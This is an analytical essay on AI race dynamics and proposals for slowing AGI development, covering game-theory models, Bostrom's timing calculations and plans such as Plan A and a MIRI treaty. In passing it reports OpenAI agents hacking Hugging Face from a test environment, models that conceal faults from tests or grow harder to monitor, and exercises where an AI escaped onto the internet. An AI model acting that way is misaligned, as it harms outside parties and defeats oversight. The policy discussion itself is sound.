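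In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), MIT physicist Max Tegmark criticises the "entente" strategy, in which a coalition of democracies scales up AI quickly and uses its lead to gain military superiority. He calls the result a "suicide race" because both sides lose massively if either one builds AGI. In an ordinary arms race the winner ends up better off than the loser, but Tegmark thinks people will probably build AGI before they know how to control it.

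If Tegmark is right, winning is worth almost nothing, and a country gains very little by racing, even against a rival that races. But his conclusion depends on a forecast of how long it will take researchers to learn to control AGI. He supports it with his own experience in the field and a challenge to companies to publish a plan for controlling AGI. This is some evidence that the problem is unsolved, but it does not show how long it will stay unsolved. Someone who accepts Tegmark's logic but puts the chance of losing control at 5% can still want to race.

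Tegmark's alternative is to develop "tool AI" at full speed, meaning controllable AI that helps people with specific goals, such as driving cars or developing medicines. Countries would hold back AGI until its developers could meet quantitative safety standards. This would combine speed with restraint by applying them to different kinds of AI. The line between the two kinds is hard to draw, since an AI system that writes software is a useful tool and also helps its developer build the next, more general model.

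Katzke and Futerman try to avoid a dispute about probabilities by starting from the racers' own assumptions. The case for a national race assumes that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. They argue that if both assumptions are true, racing is dangerous in three ways:

- **War.** A decisive advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its survival and might attack the data centres before it was finished. If the rival could steal the research instead, it might not attack, but then the leader would lose its lead.
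- **Loss of control.** Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, so a decisive advantage probably requires a very sudden jump in capability. Methods of control are least likely to keep up with a sudden jump, and an AI that could defeat every army would be a disaster if nobody controlled it.
- **Concentrated power.** Whoever controlled the AI would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies. An American project meant to defend democracy could end it.

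This is a good argument against people who want to race because they expect a decisive advantage. It doesn't apply to someone racing for a smaller prize, such as a company that wants next year's customers. But they would also lose less by coming second, so they have less reason to take large risks.

Katzke and Futerman admit that racing can still be rational when trust is missing. In one of their examples, the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States doesn't. If American leaders consider Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, they will build it. The disagreement is then about how much trust is necessary. In Katzke and Futerman's example of a trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1 and holding back alone 0. A country with those payoffs should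 hold back if it is more than 11% sure that its rival will too, which is much less than the 60% in the table above. Both thresholds depend on payoffs chosen for illustration.

In RAND's model, a country never does better by holding back while its rival races, because a second racing country adds nothing to the harm the first one causes. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that the risk depends on who wins. A racing country that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a careful country that wins has none. Each country measures the harm relative to the value of a safe victory, which is set at 1.

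The preprint's formulas give two thresholds of harm for two equally capable countries in a winner-takes-all contest, when there is little doubt that superintelligence is possible. Below about 1.6, both countries race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each holds back if it trusts the other. Above 8.9, each holds back whatever the other does. In one case where the countries are less certain what it takes to build superintelligence, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a separate RAND study, also finds that growing existential risks could create conditions for cooperation.

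The preprint calls holding back a moratorium, but in its model a country that holds back can still win the race, though more slowly and safely. The result therefore supports careful development more directly than a complete halt. It also suggests that unequal rivals may find it harder to agree. Suppose one country would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice, and the harm is 2. The leader then prefers to hold back whatever its rival does, but the country behind prefers to race, because taking risks is its best chance of catching up.

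### Is AI really a race?

Many powerful people believe that AI development is a race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites a 2024 recommendation by a US congressional commission for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and President Trump's statement that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" According to Abraham and colleagues, Google co-founder Sergey Brin urged the company's AI team to work 60-hour weeks to win the race to AGI. Such beliefs can produce a race even if they are mistaken, because people act on the payoffs they expect.

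It is less clear that China is racing toward the same goal. Rendall and colleagues think it does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. However, Roussel and colleagues mention that the chief executive of Alibaba, a large Chinese technology company, has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. This is one company's plan rather than a national strategy, but that might not reassure an American official who had to guess China's intentions. If China is holding back, an American sprint to get there first could push China into racing.

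It is also uncertain whether the prize depends on being first. So far, a lead in AI has not shut out competitors. Anthropic overtook Google at the top of a leading index in November 2026, and customers can switch to a better model fairly easily. The development of most earlier technologies was not a race in the strict sense either. American companies dominated car making for decades, but other countries later built successful car industries. The German army's reliance on horses in the Second World War probably had more to do with a smaller industrial base and a shortage of oil than with losing a race to invent the car.

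The main reason to expect AI to be different is recursive self-improvement. If AI speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could grow instead of shrinking, and second place might be worth very little. Researchers disagree about whether this would give a country lasting dominance. Rendall and colleagues report that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived, and that the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear deterrents even against superintelligence. Nobody has observed this kind of acceleration, so past changes of leader are only weak evidence about it.

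It is more certain that caution slows companies down. Tests and gradual releases take weeks or months, and Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model is an example. Some precautions bring commercial benefits that make up for the delay, as when a company fixes a fault that would have driven customers away. But a company has much less commercial reason to spend months looking for concealed misalignment, which its customers would not notice. AI development therefore clearly meets one of the two conditions for a race, and may or may not meet the other.

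### The argument that the strategies are incompatible

The case against combining a race with the incremental strategy has four premises:

1. Gradual change needs enough time between steps for people to see the effects and correct mistakes.
2. Racing removes that time.
3. Coordinating on a slower pace requires each developer to give up a possible advantage.
4. Developers who are racing will not give it up.

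If all four are true, nobody can follow the incremental strategy while the race continues.

Premise 1 follows from the strategy itself, although faster institutions would need less time. Premise 2 is true wherever caution slows developers down and they can choose how cautious to be. It would be false for a safety test that every developer had to complete, just as competition does not lead drug companies to skip their required trials. Premise 3 is hard to deny, but the advantage may be small if finishing second is nearly as good as finishing first.

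Premise 4 is the weakest. Under it, racing is a fixed trait of some developers, but in a stag hunt, a country with unchanged preferences races if it distrusts its rival and holds back if it doesn't. A country that puts the harm at 4 in the RAND table would give up the advantage if it were more than 60% sure that its rival would do the same. A country that puts the harm at 1 would race even if it were certain of its rival's restraint, so premise 4 is true of that country.

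## Arguments for building quickly, including speed now for caution later

Some people who want AGI soon also want developers to be careful. They argue that hurrying now will make later progress smoother, teach people more about AI, or give a careful developer enough time to stop just before the dangerous part. If they are right, racing doesn't always remove the time between steps, and the second premise of the incompatibility argument is too strong. Others defend speed because people are dying while they wait for medicine that AGI could bring.

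### Using up the overhang

In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), Sam Altman wrote that many people at OpenAI thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and for its successors to improve slowly. Two outsiders tried to reconstruct the reasoning that year in *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, though neither fully accepted it. Takeoff here means the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Their version of the argument has four premises:

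1. A slow takeoff without sudden jumps is safer than a fast or jumpy one.
2. A slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes early.
3. A month during takeoff is worth more than a month before it.
4. People can get through a slow takeoff safely.

The first premise is close to the incremental strategy. When each model is only slightly more capable than the last, governments have time to respond. Researchers can also use each model to help make the next one safe, which is harder if the next one is far more capable.

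The second premise depends largely on overhang. If governments froze the size of training runs for three years, companies could keep buying chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the hardware for running AI grows about two and a half times a year. If the hardware for training grew as fast, a developer could use almost sixteen times as much compute when the freeze ended, and might have better methods as well. If companies instead used their chips as they arrived, there would be no such sudden jump. The post adds that an early takeoff is easier to coordinate, because in 2023 there were only a handful of frontier developers, all Western and most openly worried about the risks.

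Premise 2 has held up poorly. Companies did use the chips they had in 2023, but the results attracted money for many more, so building early also increased the supply. Three years of growth at the rate above produces the same sixteenfold increase without any freeze. The post included a footnote that its claim about compute might fail if the race intensified. By February 2024 people were discussing another post, *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, and its complaint seems fair, since someone who wants to use up an overhang shouldn't also want to create a new one. Coordination has not become easier either, now that Alibaba has a roadmap to superintelligence. The length of task that AI can complete went from doubling every seven months to every four, although the strategy was meant to produce a slower takeoff.

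This doesn't completely refute the argument. Nobody knows how fast AI would have improved if developers had started later with more chips, and the public has at least seen a series of models rather than one enormous jump. But there is little sign that building quickly in 2023 has led to slower development in 2026.

Overhang is a better argument against ending a restraint suddenly than against having one. Governments could raise a cap in steps, or limit new chips as well. One reader of the post pointed out that chip-making depends on a fragile supply chain across several countries, so a few participants could slow production for everyone. The unused chips would still tempt anyone who wanted to break the agreement, more so each year.

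Premise 3 matters even if premise 2 is false, because a pause now may leave less time later. Another reader estimated that if better algorithms matter about as much as better hardware, and a pause stops only the algorithms, then a pause gains six months now and loses three months later. That is worthwhile unless a later month is more than twice as valuable as an earlier one. The reader who mentioned supply chains guessed that a later month is ten times as valuable for alignment research, in which case the pause loses far more than it gains. These are guesses by forum commenters, but they show that the case for a pause depends on how much more valuable later months are than earlier ones.

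### Releasing early and often

The same post gives a case for releasing models early, a practice OpenAI has long favoured. Real use reveals faults that developers' tests miss. Early release also prompts regulators to act and gives everyone else time to adapt. Holding a model back may achieve little if a rival releases something similar a few months later, and the public then faces a larger jump in capability. On this view, frequent small releases are already step-by-step change, and companies can make them while competing.

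More frequent releases make each step smaller, but they would not leave more time for learning. If capability doubles every four months, a monthly release would add only 19%, while a yearly one would multiply capability by eight. If a harm took a year to appear, twelve more releases would have come out by then, and people would struggle to tell which release had caused it. Frequent release is therefore suited to catching faults that users notice within days, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice.

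The argument also assumes that the public is using roughly what the developer has, which was more plausible in 2023 than it is now. METR traced the recent acceleration at Anthropic to unreleased models, and OpenAI has held back GPT-6.1 Astra. If a company uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and capability keeps doubling every four months, the company's best model is about 2.8 times as capable as the one the public is reacting to. The public's feedback is real, but it concerns an older model. In the worst cases, feedback may also come from people harmed by a model rather than from its users, as when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face from inside a test environment.

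Internal use is also harder to reverse. A company can withdraw a product, but if it has used a model for months to write code and design experiments, withdrawing that model doesn't remove the results already built into the next one.

Gradual release could better meet the conditions for learning if companies treated a model's first internal use as a release. They would begin with a few tasks and let outsiders see the results before allowing more. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research is a small step in this direction. Two weeks is long enough to catch obvious misbehavior but probably much too short to catch a model that hides its faults.

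### Gaining a lead and spending it

A developer might also hurry to build a lead, then use it to slow down when AI becomes dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who did not expect China to stop, wanted the United States to be far enough ahead to have time for safety work at the critical stage. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, discusses the same plan for a single company in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He finds it relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and the pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up.

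For the plan to work, the leading company has to be more careful than its rivals, recognise the dangerous stage when it comes, and be willing to stop there. Its lead also has to be long enough to be useful, which is the easiest of these conditions to quantify.

Bostrom assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have an AGI system to study, then slows as the easy gains run out. In one of his scenarios, the risk of catastrophe falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on. He chose these rates for illustration. The table shows the results for an AI that starts with a 20% risk, along with a more hopeful case in which the rate stays at 70%.

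| Length of the pause | Risk left on Bostrom's schedule | Risk left if the fast rate continues |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| 3 months | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| 6 months | 13.2% | 11.0% |
| 1.3 years | 10.5% | 4.2% |
| 6.3 years | 8.1% | 0.01% |

A company with a three-month lead could use it to cut the risk of catastrophe by about five percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction is worth about 400 million lives in expectation, so even a short lead is well worth using this way. But three months wouldn't make the AI safe, since getting the risk down to 1% would take about two and a half years in the hopeful case and more than a century on Bostrom's schedule. Bostrom says it is unclear who is ahead now, and that any lead is only a few months.

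A lead can also shrink while the leader is using it to be cautious. If rivals' own AI systems double the speed of their research, they will cover a three-month gap in six weeks. And a company can't count on gaining a lead by hurrying, because its rivals can hurry too. They may all reach AGI at the same time, having lost years they could have used to prepare.

OpenAI wrote in November that its September pause came "at a real competitive cost", which is some evidence that a company will give up part of its position for safety. In the same statement, it said it wants a competitive industry in which many companies succeed, rather than a race with one winner. There are good reasons to want that, including the danger of concentrated power, but evenly matched companies have no lead that would let one of them pause without falling behind, so they would have to pause together.

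It is also doubtful that the leader would be willing to stop. It would have to give up its advantage when it was closest to winning, perhaps because of ambiguous test results. If a model conceals its faults, the results may even wrongly suggest that it is safe.

The end may not be the best time to slow down, either. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a takeoff in which delay lets researchers learn but also prolongs the use of an AI that is already dangerous. In its main case, a one-month pause at the start reduces the cumulative hazard by 0.117, which makes survival about 12% more likely. A pause helps less the later it comes, and after month 15.9 it does harm, because the current model is by then dangerous to keep running and few steps remain for new knowledge to make safer. If companies move their research compute into safety work during the pause, they learn 2.16 times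 as fast, and a pause remains useful until month 16.7.

The paper accepts that this result can reverse if stronger models make safety research more productive, as Bostrom expects. So the case for hurrying first and slowing later depends on how much more researchers can learn from a very capable model than from a weaker one. Bostrom's view has some merit, since it is hard to study the faults of a system that doesn't exist. But OpenAI reports that its models have become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable. If that continues, researchers who wait for the final system may find it harder to understand than any earlier model, even if it is also the most informative to study.

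### The lives and income that delay costs

Bostrom's main reason for wanting AGI reasonably soon is that about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. People alive today can expect about 40 more years on average. He assumes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so about 1,400 more years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it now gives a longer expected life than never building it when

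(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true if x is below 97%. If AI would add only 20 years to people's lives, x would have to be below 33%.

Of course, people can also wait until AI is safer. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r the rate at which safety work reduces the risk. A little more waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. From Bostrom's formulas, these effects balance when the risk has fallen to

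(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r).

If safety work cuts the risk by 10% a year, r is about 0.105, and the best time to launch is when the risk reaches 19%. If it cuts the risk by half each year, r is about 0.69, and it is worth waiting until the risk is 3.4%. The risk at the start affects how long it takes to reach that level, but not the level itself. Some of the delays that Bostrom calculates are:

| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
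|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The best delay is long when the initial risk is high and safety work reduces it steadily but slowly. It is shorter when safety work finishes quickly, and usually also when the work achieves almost nothing, since waiting then brings little benefit. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, valuing each future year 3% less than the one before lengthens the best delay from 8 months to 2.6 years. But if life after AGI would also be twice as good as life now, it is best to launch at once. Old, sick and poor people generally have more reason to hurry than young and comfortable ones.

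Bostrom then lets people choose both when AGI becomes possible and how long to wait before deploying it. In one scenario, AGI is five years away by default, the risk is 20%, and safety research goes faster once AGI exists. The best plan is to develop AGI immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the benefits 3.7 years earlier than if people had neither hurried nor paused. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarised the paper in his newsletter Import AI (2026) by writing that slowing down "might make sense at the very end of the exponential, but it's risky".

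The final pause in this plan can include the incremental strategy. When Bostrom adds safety tests to his model, the best launch date depends on the results. Developers launch early if the AI keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. But tests of the kind he assumes can't reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% risk, so they are much better at identifying a terrible system than at confirming that a system is safe.

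Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, criticizes Bostrom's paper in *Full speed ahead!* (2026). He objects that it counts only people alive today, although many of them care about future generations. He also doubts that ordinary people would accept anything like these risks in exchange for living to 1,000, and complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

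These objections are serious, and the first changes the answer a great deal. As *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* recounts, Bostrom himself once estimated that the future could hold more than 10²³ human lives, so that even a minuscule reduction in extinction risk would be worth more than billions of lives saved by faster technology. One can reject that argument, as the essay does, and still think that human extinction would be worse than just the deaths of the people alive at the time. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future generations for later work and that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

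Adding up expected years also has a problem. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the share of people who die instead of the chance that everyone does. By his first inequality, it would then be worth killing 97% of humanity so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that average life expectancy isn't enough to guide a decision of this size.

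The economist Charles Jones looked at income as well as lifespan. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, supposes that AI raises consumption by g a year but brings a yearly chance δ of human extinction. It is then worth using AI for as long as

v < g/δ,

where v is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For an average American v is about 6, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer v rises, since they have more to lose and another dollar means less to them.

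If g is 10% and δ is 1%, then g/δ is 10, and people should use AI until v has risen from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on how quickly the benefit of extra consumption shrinks as people get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, people should continue for 40 years, become 55 times as rich and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If wellbeing instead approaches a ceiling, another standard assumption, they should stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of 4%. If δ is 2%, g/δ is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so they should not start. Jones says that his two values of δ are "completely made up", so the example mainly shows how sensitive the answer is to the assumptions.

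Longer life changes Jones's results more than wealth does. In a second version of the model, AI poses a one-time risk of extinction at the start. If wellbeing has a ceiling, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption raises the limit only to 7.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit for 10% growth rises to 29%. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life directly offset the years lost to extinction.

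In these models, then, the main reason to accept a large risk is to get better medicine. That may weigh against a race to AGI. If narrower AI systems could extend life first, people would lose less by waiting for the more dangerous kind. In one of Bostrom's scenarios with an initial risk of 50%, a sharp fall in the death rate before launch lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3. Bostrom doubts that such a fall would come quickly, because new treatments must pass clinical trials and then reach patients around the world.

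Jones mentions the possibility that waiting makes AI safer but leaves it out of his model. Houlden (2024) adds it in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After correcting an error in his code in August 2025, Houlden found that some pause is best in certain cases.

All of these calculations assume a single decision-maker who acts for everyone and has no rivals, so someone can accept Bostrom's plan and still doubt that competing companies could carry it out. The companies would readily hurry, but to pause afterward they would have to overcome the same distrust that keeps countries racing in a stag hunt.

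### Fast research and slow adoption

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think fast research and gradual change conflict much less than they seem to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing useful products, and adopting them. Methods may advance quickly, but people and organisations change more slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Factories took decades to benefit much from electricity, because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over a similar period.

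If so, the doubling time in the earlier formula should describe how fast AI changes people's lives, not how fast models improve on tests. Those changes may be slow enough for governments to let research continue and still have time to correct its effects. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to make society more resilient to accidents and misuse, and oppose drastic restrictions on who may develop AI.

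Some evidence from 2026 supports them. Even Kokotajlo, who expects AI to automate AI research within a few years, thinks that people use existing models for only a fraction of what they could. Anthropic's staff also reported productivity gains to METR that were larger than the gains in the company's overall progress, which suggests that bottlenecks are real, unless the staff overrated themselves. If even an AI company loses most of its staff's individual gains before they reach its overall results, a hospital or a ministry will probably lose more.

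But AI research is less likely to adopt AI slowly, because the companies that build the tools are also the first to use them. Anthropic can use a new model to write code without first persuading a cautious outside customer, such as a hospital board, to adopt it. METR tentatively attributed most of the recent acceleration there to help from AI, so in this industry invention and adoption already speed each other up. Slow adoption in the rest of the economy does little to restrain that loop, except by providing less revenue to fund it.

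Some harms don't depend on adoption. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that stronger computer security is the kind of resilience they recommend, and that the attack was serious but survivable. That answer is reasonable as long as attackers are weak enough for ordinary defences to catch up. It would be less reassuring if automated research produced a much stronger system within a few months, while defenders were still adopting the previous year's tools.

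## Arguments for a slowdown of a decade or more

In Bostrom's plan, developers hurry to AGI and slow down only at the end. Other people want to slow down before AGI arrives, and for much longer. Thomas Larsen, lead author of *AI 2040: Plan A*, wants development to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Others propose twenty years, or a halt with no end date. They all think AI is advancing too fast for people to correct their mistakes, but they disagree about how slow progress should be and what must happen before it speeds up again.

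### An option that people dismissed early

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, published the essay *Let's think about slowing down AI* in December 2022. At the time, most people who worried about AI risk worked on making AI safe and treated slowing it down as hopeless or extreme. Grace thought they had given up on slowing it down without looking into it, because they imagined a worldwide ban, which sounded impossible, and overlooked smaller measures that might each gain some time without a treaty. For example, a researcher can refuse to work on the most dangerous projects, and a company can keep a discovery to itself.

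Grace also listed technologies that people have held back despite their possible benefits, including human cloning, geoengineering and nuclear power. In one example, US regulators blocked human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about half a million people a year.

Grace's list is good evidence that people sometimes give up valuable technologies, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a country that clones people gains no power over one that doesn't. She answered that people should check whether AI offers such power, since racing makes sense only if the payoffs are right. The vaccine example also supports her opponents' case, because it shows that a restriction can last thirty years and cause many deaths.

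Her complaint that people had dismissed the subject too early looks more justified now than in 2022, because the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic themselves propose limits on AI progress. They have not shown that such limits would work.

### Plan A, from 2029 to 2040

Plan A is the most detailed proposal for a long slowdown. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Without the deal between the United States and China, *AI 2040* puts the arrival of superintelligence in 2030 instead of 2040. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) summarises the events year by year.

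In the scenario, the American president proposes an agreement in 2029 and China accepts. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains China's reasons in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. Chinese leaders share some of the American worries about losing control, and because China is behind, an enforced tie would improve their position. All new training then stops while each side finds out where the other's chips are. Companies can still run the models they already have. By the end of the year, most of the world has joined the agreement.

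Research restarts in 2030 under a capability ceiling. The two countries raise it at the same time and by the same amount, and the resulting AI is available to everyone. By 2035, AI is at least as good as the top human experts in every field, and the countries stop raising the ceiling. During the pause, developers keep these AIs in closely guarded data centres and put enormous numbers of them to work on alignment. Around 2040, regulators trust the results enough to permit a careful move to superintelligence.

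The agreement rests on four principles, which Kokotajlo explained to 80,000 Hours:

- Buy time. Developers may not let automated AI research run away.
- Make research public. Companies publish how they train frontier models and what goes on in their research clusters, while customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely. Several companies in several countries reach about the same level, so nobody gets an overwhelming lead.
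- Keep progress reversible. If the agreement fails, the parties destroy the compute they have added since it began, which removes the overhang.

These principles give people much of what they need to learn from small steps. Outsiders can see what developers changed and have longer to notice the effects, and mistakes are easier to undo. Hamamoto reports rough estimates by Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote the plan, that getting from AI that can automate coding to AI that could seize control from people would take about one year in a race and about six under Plan A. A regulator that needed six months to respond to a problem would use half of that time in a race, but a twelfth of it under Plan A.

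The agreement itself would be a large step, however. Within about a year, the two countries would stop training, open their data centres to each other and persuade most of the world to join. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that this requires America to command its companies as China does, and China to be as open to auditors as America. He would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side could take back, and treat Plan A as a distant possible endpoint. This would fit the incremental strategy better, but it would work only if AI progressed slowly enough for the parties to complete the early stages in time.

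### Why a decade instead of a few months

Kokotajlo argues that a few months would not be enough because developers will probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, reassess, and perhaps repeat some training with a different design. Safe methods may themselves also be slower. He compares safety to seat belts and airbags, which make a car more expensive. If a safe training method needed ten times as much compute, training would take ten times as long for a developer with a fixed number of chips.

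Kokotajlo thinks even a decade would probably be too short for human researchers alone to solve alignment. He is more hopeful about a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times as fast as a person, who might solve it in a few years. Plan A therefore proposes that AI advance quickly to the level of top experts, then stay there while it does most of the research.

This also answers an objection from the economist Maxwell Tabarrok, quoted in thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Tabarrok asks what anyone could have worked out about making Claude Mythos safe if AI had stopped in 2023. Perhaps researchers could not have worked out much, since they would have had no such model to study. But Larsen replied that he isn't recommending a pause at today's level. Tabarrok's question is harder to answer for people who want to halt AI now.

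### What the slowdown would be like

Most people would not experience Plan A as slow. According to 80,000 Hours, the American economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33 (growth is normally around 3%), and countries cap their growth at one doubling a year by limiting and trading permits for compute. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still work, and most people live on a "citizen's dividend" funded by fees on compute and robots. Hamamoto, who checked the scenario again in October, gives somewhat different numbers, with growth of about 50% in 2032 and an employment rate that falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038. In his account, the dividend starts at $45,000 for each American adult in 2032 and reaches about $1 million by 2035.

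All these figures come from the authors' own economic model, and they admit they are unsure of them. Growth could easily be much lower, since new drugs still need trials and new factories still need land and planning permission. Slower growth would weaken the political argument, because the authors count on the dividend to keep people content while they lose their jobs, but it would not weaken the safety argument.

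Kokotajlo and his coauthors don't expect governments to adopt Plan A. They put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours, while Hamamoto and Friedman both give a range of 3–15%. Kokotajlo has changed his own estimate once, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. Hamamoto reports that the group considers a race at nearly full speed the most likely outcome, at 25–50%.

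Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if governments carried out Plan A. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone's lives, but supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse. Lifland is more pessimistic, and puts the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI at 72% under Plan A and 25% in a race. He says he is not at all confident in the exact numbers, only that Plan A is much better than racing.

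Governments might also agree too late. Kokotajlo's team has run about a hundred exercises in which people play presidents, companies and AIs. In about four of them, the leaders agreed to shut down most data centres and rebuild slowly because an AI had escaped and was hiding on the internet. The players invented these events, so they are weak evidence about what real leaders would do. But they illustrate the risk of relying on a frightening incident to produce an agreement, since the incident may be impossible to reverse by then.

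### Twenty years, or as long as it takes

*A Narrow Path* (2024), by Andrea Miotti and three co-authors, proposes a longer plan with three phases. In the first, laws and institutions are meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, countries build an international system strong enough to survive rivalries between them. Scientists develop the theory and engineering needed for very powerful AI that stays under human control only in the third phase. The 20 years are time to prepare, and nobody would be obliged to launch a superintelligence when they end.

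In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre worries about AI systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very capable but narrow, and a chatbot can be general but still need constant human direction. Aguirre would encourage such tools but prevent developers from combining all three properties at or above the human level. He suggests capping training at 10²⁷ FLOP until countries agree to lift the cap, and sets no date for that.

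The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that has warned about superintelligence for many years. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty, led by the United States and China, that would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither.

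Developers passed the draft's upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow for new models. People could keep using current AI that is safe. The draft also bans research that advances toward superintelligence, because better methods would otherwise weaken a compute limit every year. If such methods halved the compute needed for a given ability each year, after ten years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model about as capable as one trained today at Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

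Scher and colleagues would keep the halt until people can develop superintelligence safely, which they say could take decades. They want almost every country to take part. They estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before someone else did.

| Proposal | What developers could still do | How long | What would end it |
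|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Train better models up to a rising ceiling, then stop at the level of top experts | About a decade | High confidence in alignment, which comes in 2040 in the scenario |
| *A Narrow Path* | Build AI well short of superintelligence | 20 years | Lasting international institutions, then a science of controllable AI |
| *Keep the Future Human* | Build AI tools, with training runs of up to 10²⁷ FLOP | No fixed time | An international agreement to lift the cap |
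| Scher and colleagues | Use current AI and train small models | Potentially decades | Superintelligence that people can develop safely |

Only Plan A has frontier models improving in small steps throughout most of the slowdown, with time to observe each one. A halt would also remove the time pressure, but people could then learn only from the AI they already have, because nobody would build the next model. Halting makes sense if the next model might cause a disaster that people can't recover from. If it wouldn't, they would be giving up useful evidence.

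### Why Plan A's supporters reject a delay of many decades

Alexander's main worry about going too slowly is that the agreement would collapse. The START treaties limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for about three decades, but Russia suspended the last of them in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. If countries waited fifty years and the agreement then failed, they would be back in a race, having gained little from the delay.

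Friedman reports that Plan A's authors themselves see about a 48% chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. If the yearly risk stayed the same, the chance that the agreement remained sound would fall as follows:

| Years since the agreement began | Chance that it is still sound |
|---|---|
| 5 | 72% |
| 10 | 52% |
| 20 | 27% |
| 30 | 14% |
| 50 | 4% |

An agreement with these odds would probably fail within *A Narrow Path*'s twenty years. The risk could change over time, though. An agreement that survived its first few years might become a habit, as the ban on testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere did. It might also become more fragile as people forgot why they had wanted it.

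The second worry is cheating. Alexander assumes that China could hide about 1.5% of its compute, and Plan A calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to become a serious danger. If everyone else stopped for thirty years, the secret project might get far ahead of them. Kokotajlo points out that under Plan A, countries could adjust the pace of the public projects to stay ahead of a secret one. They couldn't simply go as fast as possible, because the secret project would probably be stealing their results.

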